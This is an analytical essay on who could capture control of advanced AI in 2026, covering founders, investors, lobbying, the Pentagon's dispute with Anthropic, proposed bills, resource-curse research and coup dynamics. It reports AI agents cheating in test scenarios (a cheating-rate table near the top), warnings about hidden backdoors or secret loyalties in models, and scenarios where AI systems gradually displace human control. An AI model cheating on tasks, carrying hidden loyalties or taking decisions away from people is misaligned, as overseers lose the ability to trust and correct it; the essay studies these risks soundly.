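The security company Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) also supports this conclusion.

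| Model | Developer | Who controls the developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | A charity | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Founders and a trust | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Founders | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | Musk | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Founders | 62.8% |

Google produced both a fairly honest model and the worst one in the table under the same owners, so Grok's poor score is weak evidence that control by one founder is dangerous. Cheating is also only one kind of fault, and OpenAI's good score came in the same year as the break-in.

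### Signs of restraint

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many people at these companies own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, so the signatures are some evidence of sincere concern. Employees had also used their influence in 2023, when OpenAI's staff helped bring back their chief executive.

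Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Such support requires little sacrifice until somebody acts on it. A general slowdown could also suit companies that are already ahead, by giving weaker competitors less chance to overtake them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he opposes a general pause.

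The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It went further than Mowshowitz had expected, because he had read the company's filing from a month earlier as ruling out any slowdown that competitors didn't join. New shareholders might well have preferred Anthropic to keep going at full speed, but the founders didn't need their permission, as the designers of the company's structure intended.

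The training delay probably has little effect on the wider world. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The low figure is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped. The extra time could still make Anthropic's next model safer, which the forecast doesn't measure.

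The Chinese company Moonshot has also shown restraint. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only a small part of the improvement.

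### Investors, rivals or founders?

Investors have made the race possible. OpenAI could not have trained its later models on donations, and no developer could have promised hundreds of billions of dollars to its suppliers without expecting investors or customers to pay. If investors became much more cautious, AI development would slow, whatever the founders wanted. But the companies' dependence on investors doesn't show that investors are telling them to cut corners.

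The clearest case of investors getting their way is the restructuring of OpenAI, where they made funding conditional on a change in who would receive the profits. The company's leaders also wanted this change. There is no comparable public evidence of an investor demanding that a company release a model early or shorten its safety tests. Such a demand might stay private, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that investors don't make them.

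Rivalry between the companies explains more of what they did in 2026 than pressure from investors does. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its competitors unless it automated AI research. The leaders who endorsed a slowdown wanted everyone to slow down together, as one would expect if each mainly feared being overtaken. Teams also behave this way in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which includes no investors.

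Rivalry is hard to separate from the founders' own aims, because nobody forced them to compete. OpenAI's founders had no shareholders to satisfy when they started it as a non-profit, partly to get ahead of Google. Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and launched xAI the same year. Today no shareholder could stop him from pausing, yet SpaceX keeps spending heavily on AI. This is consistent with wanting rivals to stop but being unwilling to let them win.

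Taking votes away from investors therefore doesn't remove the pressure to hurry. It gives more weight to the judgement of a few founders, who may be more patient than the stock market, as Amodei was in November, or less patient. The evidence suggests that much of the haste comes from competition, which somewhat supports the view that a sole developer would be more careful. But the incidents of 2026 show that even developers who talk constantly about safety make basic errors.

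Pressure from investors is most likely to show next at OpenAI. Given its losses and its commitments to cloud companies, OpenAI will probably need new money before Anthropic does. If its Foundation decided to hold back an important model for six months, investors couldn't vote against the decision, but they could refuse to buy more shares until the model came out.

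## Can governments restrain the AI companies, or could they become the captors?

Unlike investors, governments can ban an AI company's products, block its exports, prosecute its executives or take it over. Some people therefore expect a government to notice and stop any company that grows too powerful. For this reason, nonplus thinks company leaders acting alone are less likely to capture AI than heads of government.

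Others doubt this for two reasons. Companies might win politicians over with money, or move faster than officials can follow, until the state depends on them. Stead and Hobbs warn that a company could dictate terms to a government that can't do without the computing power or models the company controls. Or a government might control the companies well, and its head might then use their technology to escape every other restraint. Guarding against both dangers is hard because an executive strong enough to control the companies is itself harder to control.

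### Powers that governments could lose

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still slow or halt AI development if they decided to do so in a few years. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In the plan he considers, governments ban training runs above a limit on computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Rival states inspect one another, because none would hold back for long without knowing that the others were too. People could keep using existing models.

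The plan relies on training a model being much easier to detect than running one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. Governments therefore need to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build another model that could.

Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose this option. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. These are some of the main ones:

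| What governments could lose | How it could happen | Can they get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where the chips are | Smuggling, secret stockpiles, sales to many small buyers | With difficulty |
| Ability to track new chips | Production spreads beyond a few factories | With difficulty |
| A workable limit on training | Better methods need far less computing power | Almost impossible |
| Control of a dangerous model | Someone trains it, releases it or steals it | Almost impossible |
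| Public support for restrictions | Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
| Independence from AI companies | Lobbying, wealth and AI-generated persuasion | Yes |

Better methods could defeat the limit on training quickly or slowly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can't find clusters of 100 chips. The requirement would have to fall a thousandfold before someone could train the model in secret. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, that takes

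$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln r}\text{ years}$$

which is 6.3 years at the slow end of the range and 1.7 at the fast end.

A government couldn't solve the problem by ordering a company to delete a dangerous model, because nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. The trained parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

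Barnett rates company influence as reversible, but he also thinks it could deepen society's dependence on AI and make states less willing to accept inspections. A few years of successful lobbying might be enough to do permanent damage, because voting out the politicians who had listened to the companies wouldn't get rid of a dangerous model trained in the meantime.

Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. That reasoning could justify precautions at almost any time, though his first steps are fairly modest, such as finding out where chips are and requiring companies to report what their models can do. He also wants to keep chip production concentrated and have small users rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.

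Keeping chips and models in few hands would help a government restrain AI, but it would also mean an aspiring autocrat had fewer places to seize. Foreign inspectors would be looking for forbidden training runs, and might not object if a president used permitted models against domestic opponents. People who rely on competition to prevent capture want chips and models in many hands, which Barnett counts as a loss of control.

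### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023, and Meta spent $24.4 million. In 2026 the industry put far more into super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, one of the two largest AI political spending networks, opposes strict regulation and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. The other, Public First, supports regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group in its network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published by The Intercept, gives the networks' spending, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays the figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores,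 a congressional candidate and New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost, but because the $21.3 million includes money from both sides, the result doesn't show how much the industry's spending mattered.

By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, while its network reported having $34 million in cash. It had also passed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

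The November midterms went badly for the industry. Cryptocurrency and AI companies together spent $250 million on them, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The industries' side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Their super PACs had put $74.7 million into the losing side of those races and $28.3 million into the winning side. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress, helped in some key races by anger about data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

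It is evidently hard to win close elections for an unpopular cause with money, but money may work better when it attracts less public attention. White notes that most of the races the two industries spent money on were safe seats, which their candidates were going to win anyway. Spending there may still get a donor the winner's attention. The companies could also afford far more, since $250 million is less than a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

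### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

The clearest test of whether a government or an AI company has more power began as an argument over a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibitions were only contractual, and Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

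In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address, a point that two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), later made in court. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

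Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or the department might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge, Rita Lin, later pointed out that applying the label meant treating Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act meant treating it as essential.

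Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began to drop its technology within days.

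Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic could easily survive without a $200 million agreement. The ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic was much more dangerous, because Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all work for the military and supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had fully obeyed the ban, Anthropic might have lost many of the machines it runs on.

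### Two laws and two courts

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert military computer systems. Congress passed it after growing worried about attacks on those systems in 2010.

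The government's whole written case was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also rejected the ban on contractors, but accepted that the department could choose its own AI suppliers.

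On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the other law, a 2018 statute that covers people who "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. The majority decided that neither word requires bad intent, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, an industry group, supported Anthropic in court.

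Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could exclude any supplier that openly insisted on contract terms it considered unreasonable.

Both rulings were in effect after the September decision, so Lin's judgment protects Anthropic from the wider boycott, but the 2018 law still lets the department exclude it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit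 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why both sides cite the dispute

The two uses that Anthropic refused, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, alarm people who fear heads of government because both would be very useful to a leader who wanted to rule without public consent. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". The courts took six months to reach a final judgment, and in April the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The appeals court weighed the financial risk to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

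Competition didn't protect Anthropic's restrictions either. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to gain leverage over an army, as Forethought hopes, but a president who wants obedient AI needs only one supplier to agree.

People who fear the companies can point to Hegseth's complaint that "unelected tech executives" were trying to seize a veto over military operations. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Yet Anthropic's terms would have settled two questions of national policy for any agency that used Claude, and a company might use similar leverage for worse ends once armed forces could not operate without its models. Michael's memo also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, which are similar to the secret loyalties that worry Forethought. The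 government produced no evidence of either in Claude, but the general danger is real.

The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the company's Mythos model in April, while the designation was still in place. That month Amodei held talks with White House officials that the company called "productive and constructive". A sufficiently useful model gives its developer some bargaining power even with a hostile government.

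On balance, the dispute is better evidence of the government's strength than of the company's. Anthropic had one of the best models in the world and was supported in court by former heads of the armed services, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges, but it still lost its defence work. The government punished Anthropic for refusing but did not make it comply. It never carried out its threat to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic kept both restrictions.

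### Three bills and a task force

Congress has not yet passed a law to regulate frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so states could still act if the federal regulator did nothing.

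| Proposal | What sets it apart | Where control would go |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Mostly to the executive |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | To the executive |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, limits on the pace of progress, liability for harm | To the executive and partly to the courts |

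All three would take power from the companies, but most of it would go to the executive, because the president appoints and can dismiss the head of the Commerce Department. Without binding standards, the regulator under the FRONTIER Act might have a lot of discretion over which models to block. The MONITOR Act could give a vindictive president a stronger weapon than the one used against Anthropic, since withholding approval would keep a model from every customer, not just the government and its contractors. The act might do less about a model that a company used only for its own research.

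The SAFE AI Act would spread control more widely. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, so victims could sue without waiting for an official to act. Its resident evaluators could also discover a company's lead that outsiders had missed. But the Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is a great deal of power to give one administration. Most of the measures would also take 18 months to start. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can handle would grow 32-fold in that period.

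Congress could keep a president from using such powers for personal ends by giving the regulator's leaders fixed terms, requiring published reasons for every refusal, and having the evaluators' findings go to legislators as well as the White House. The new Congress may be more eager to regulate than the old one, but Trump could veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

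Meanwhile, on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). The task force answers to the presidency. It can't make laws, but it can advise the president on using existing powers, which are already broad after the September ruling. It therefore moves control towards the executive and gives Congress no comparable source of advice.

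### How China restrained Ant

The Chinese government can restrain a technology company without a new law or a court's approval. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised the country's financial regulators. Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares, which would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its dominant position. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, reducing his share of the votes from more than half to about 6 per cent.

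Besides being annoyed, regulators had financial reasons to act. Ant arranged a huge number of loans but kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, so banks carried most of the risk. A government that can act within days can deal with a real danger before it grows.

Ant apologised to investors and didn't fight the decision in court. Anthropic sued the US government, won one case, and floated its shares eight weeks after losing the other. A company that can do this is harder for a government to control, but it can also refuse to help a ruler who wants to escape checks on their power. Alibaba, which now develops some of China's leading AI models, would find it much harder to refuse.

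## Do rulers still need the cooperation of ordinary people?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had something the Pentagon wanted. Ordinary people have long had similar leverage over their rulers, who need soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers. People in these roles can ask for something in return or stop cooperating.

One argument holds that a small group could seize power, and another that owners could gain control without a seizure. Both assume that AI could end rulers' need for ordinary people's cooperation, and both are weaker if people can keep their power after they stop being useful.

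### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. It argues that states and companies look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the position of whoever is in charge, by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools, roads and courts because they make its citizens more productive.

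Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state gets $15,000 back. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $20,000, the state gets back only $6,000, and a government that cared only about revenue would stop funding the schooling.

Rentier states, which depend mainly on income from a resource, already have less reason to invest in their people. Drago and Laine expect governments that depend on taxes from AI companies to behave similarly. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that AI will have had a similar effect to oil when other countries' budgets look more like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

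Drago and Laine expect AI to reduce rulers' dependence on ordinary people more than oil does. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs too. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody in power would gain from paying for them. Companies could also manage without ordinary customers by selling land, energy, computing power and robots to one another. A government could tax AI companies to give everyone an income, but they fear it would fall behind countries that didn't.

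### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about states, but they think power may end up with no person at all. They think the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well now. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

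People could lose their influence without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI decide. Armies and ministries face the same pressure from foreign rivals. People might end up richer than ever but with little say in anything, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

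Fixing one system can weaken another. For example, if the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can live without jobs, but they then rely for their income on a state that no longer needs their cooperation.

Drago and Laine expect people to control the AI economy, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might eventually make so many decisions that even presidents and shareholders would have formal authority but no real control. In that case, capture by a few people might be only a stage before nobody is in control.

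A critique titled *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stayed bad at physical work, for example, rulers would still need plumbers and infantry.

### Does oil money keep autocrats in power?

Oil states are an example of governments that can pay their bills without taxing their people much. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil tended to be more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. One explanation he tested was a "rentier effect", in which rulers use oil money to keep taxes low and reward supporters, so that fewer people demand a say in government.

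Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged this kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Because oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil, the study followed each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. It found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight showed the pattern a resource curse would produce.

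Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found a curse after about 1980. Most of the two centuries revealed little about oil, since as late as 1949 only four countries produced more than $100 worth per person a year, in 2007 dollars. Haber and Menaldo had also noted that many resource-rich countries became more democratic over time, but countries without oil did so much faster. These are the yearly chances of a transition to democracy:

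| Period | Countries with little or no oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country without oil would have a 56 per cent chance of a transition over 22 years, and a country with oil would have a 29 per cent chance. For countries producing more than $500 of oil per person, the yearly chance was 0.74 per cent.

Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, seven Western companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or demanded better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove this explanation, because the records of nationalisation aren't good enough.

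If they are right, a government that owns or heavily taxes AI companies would become more independent of its citizens than one whose country just uses a lot of AI. Profits that stayed with private owners would make those owners richer without making the government less dependent on taxpayers.

Oil has a fairly small measured effect on democracy. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 to 5 points out of 100 over five years, depending on when oil is assumed to have begun harming democracy. They think this understates the effect on autocracies because the model also includes democracies, where other studies find no average effect.

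Other researchers disagree about how oil affects democracy. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil tends to go with less democracy, but that the link varies a lot between regions. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* found no robust long-run effect. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and concluded that robust evidence shows petroleum helps authoritarian governments last.

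This evidence therefore supports Drago and Laine's prediction more strongly for autocracies than for the United States, where much of the most advanced AI is being built. AI's effect may also be larger than this evidence suggests, because oil lets rulers do without taxpayers but not without soldiers, police or officials.

### What rulers do with the windfall

Autocrats with similar amounts of resource money have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 of it per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

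The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, argue that fear of revolt led some oil monarchs to build welfare states. Drago and Laine don't think this would protect people from rulers with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and put down uprisings with drones. A ruler who had bought off the population could also stop paying once the danger had passed.

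Norway did well because it had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it found oil, with little corruption, working courts and a press that examined what the government did with public money. It gets about a third of its government revenue from oil, roughly the same share as the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets from mining. But Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, while almost three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day.

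*Natural Resources* (Van der Ploeg, 2011) names Botswana alongside Norway as a success. Botswana topped Ross's list of the countries most reliant on non-fuel minerals. It held its first national election in 1965, two years before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. It has remained a democracy, although one party won every election until 2024.

Larger studies also suggest that earlier institutions matter. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) examined 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of a political curse when they did not account for existing institutions. Masi and Ricciuti found in *Oil discoveries and democracy* that the effect of discovering oil differed between countries. Drago and Laine cite it as showing that most countries became less democratic after a discovery, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots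 over Barrels* that Guyana's recent discovery of enormous amounts of oil hasn't transformed its politics as the theory predicts.

The United States and Europe had democratic institutions long before any AI windfall, as Norway did before it found oil, and that is a reason for some optimism. But Norway's institutions still depended on people after the oil arrived. Its judges, tax inspectors, journalists and police officers could refuse to go along with a government that tried to keep the money for itself. If AI replaced people in these jobs, having had good institutions beforehand might help less.

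### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers have already lost some of their need for soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures on the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They argue that railways made armies of millions possible because armies that large would have starved if they had to live off the surrounding land. After 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in war, wartime armies were about two million larger on average. The share of the population under arms, which had averaged 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth century, rose by 2.1 percentage points.

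After about 1970, this share fell to roughly its level before the railways. Onorato and colleagues attribute the fall to missiles and other weapons that strike accurately from a distance, although the great powers have fought few wars since then.

Many scholars think the need for soldiers forced rulers to share power. In a working paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that when states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, elites began to provide public services and take less for themselves so that people would be willing to fight. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about political rights. Comparing Onorato and colleagues' dates for universal conscription with the dates when nearly all men got the vote gives mixed support for that claim.

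| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 1813 | 1867, for the North German parliament |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| France | 1905, after a brief attempt in 1793–94 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |

Italy and Britain explicitly linked the vote to military service. Italy's 1912 law gave the vote to illiterate men under 30 only if they had done military service, and Britain's 1918 law let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21. But Japanese conscripts waited half a century for the vote, and Frenchmen could vote long before the army stopped letting richer men avoid service. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 even though they weren't needed as soldiers.

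The period after mass armies shrank is more relevant to AI. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone. The United States had lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting men too young to vote. Ordinary people have therefore kept their political rights for about half a century after the military stopped needing them.

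Economic gains may be less secure. Onorato and colleagues note that the mass wars of the twentieth century coincided with large falls in the income share of the rich and more progressive taxes. In Britain and the United States, that share has risen again since about 1980, though for many reasons besides the size of armies.

When conscription ended, ordinary people lost only one source of leverage, since rulers still needed them as workers and taxpayers. AI could remove all of these sources within a few decades, and no country has experienced that.

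### Why soldiers go along with coups

Naunihal Singh concludes in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. He bases this on data from 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. This picture is less comforting than the one usually held by people who count on soldiers to stop a coup, in which soldiers refuse out of conscience.

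A simple calculation shows the logic. Let *p* be the chance, in a soldier's opinion, that the coup will succeed. Backing a failed coup brings a punishment *F*, resisting a successful one brings a punishment *R*, and *D* is how much the soldier dislikes helping to overthrow the government. The soldier joins if

$$p > \frac{F+D}{F+R}$$

If both punishments are 10 and the dislike is 2, the soldier joins once success looks more than 60 per cent likely. If the dislike is 10 or more, the soldier never joins. A plotter who makes victory look inevitable, for example by announcing it from a captured radio station, can therefore get many soldiers to join a coup they oppose.

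Singh studied ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and found that senior officers, middle-ranking officers and ordinary soldiers had each started some of them. He also examined the coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991, which Boris Yeltsin publicly defied and which collapsed after three days.

Human soldiers therefore protect a government less reliably than the premise suggests, but a coup is still risky because plotters can't be sure which side the soldiers will take. A plotter with an army of obedient machines would know. Even a small number of machines might be enough, because robots on the streets of the capital could convince human soldiers that the plotter was going to win. But machines built to obey the law would refuse to take part, however likely the coup was to succeed. Defenders could also use AI to expose false claims of victory and show which units were still loyal.

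Singh's cases all involved human armies, so they don't show how an automated one would behave.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Chinese police have used AI against unrest for years, which allows a more direct test. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition systems. It found that local police bought more of this technology in the three months after unrest.

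Finding out whether it worked was harder, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather, since certain conditions make unrest more likely on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China. They then asked whether such weather had less effect in places where the police had already bought more AI. Their baseline estimate is

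$$\text{effect of weather on unrest} = 0.92 - 0.23A$$

where *A* is the local police's past purchases of AI, in standard deviations above the average. At average purchases the effect is 0.92, and at one standard deviation above average it is 0.69, about a quarter less. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without AI made no noticeable difference, nor did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the places buying AI were simply better governed.

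Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. That supports the premise that AI lets a government control people with fewer helpers.

The contracts also helped the AI industry. Two years after winning a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 per cent more software, some of it for commercial customers. In this case, police spending on repression funded some innovation, although Frey expects central control to hold innovation back.

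The baseline estimate is fairly imprecise, and the researchers couldn't assign AI to places at random. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's political stability doesn't come mainly from AI. Facial recognition can identify a protester, but officers still have to make the arrest. The study shows that AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs, but it doesn't show that a ruler could do without them.

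### Would voters keep their legal power?

Many people who don't work already have political influence. Pensioners in democracies no longer earn wages or serve in the army, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Everyone else might likewise keep their influence if AI took their jobs. The right to vote doesn't legally depend on the value of a person's labour, and a majority could vote to tax AI companies and share out the money.

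Kulveit and colleagues reply that laws have force only because people write, interpret and enforce them. If a president ignores a court or an election result, the outcome depends on whether officials, police officers and soldiers side with the president. Pensioners can rely on these officials, officers and soldiers partly because people in those jobs have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI drafted the laws, advised the politicians, decided the cases and policed the streets, elections might continue but matter much less.

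This reply shows that someone has to enforce the result of a vote, but not that AI systems would obey the president instead. If they reliably obeyed courts and election results, voters could be safer than they are now. Voters' power would then depend on who could change the systems' instructions.

Voters are in the best position to settle that question while governments still need people's cooperation. They could require, for example, that no president or company alone can change whose orders police and military AI systems follow. But voters may not see the need for such rules until late, and AI could influence what they want in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving voters more power over the state also gives more power to whatever shapes their opinions.

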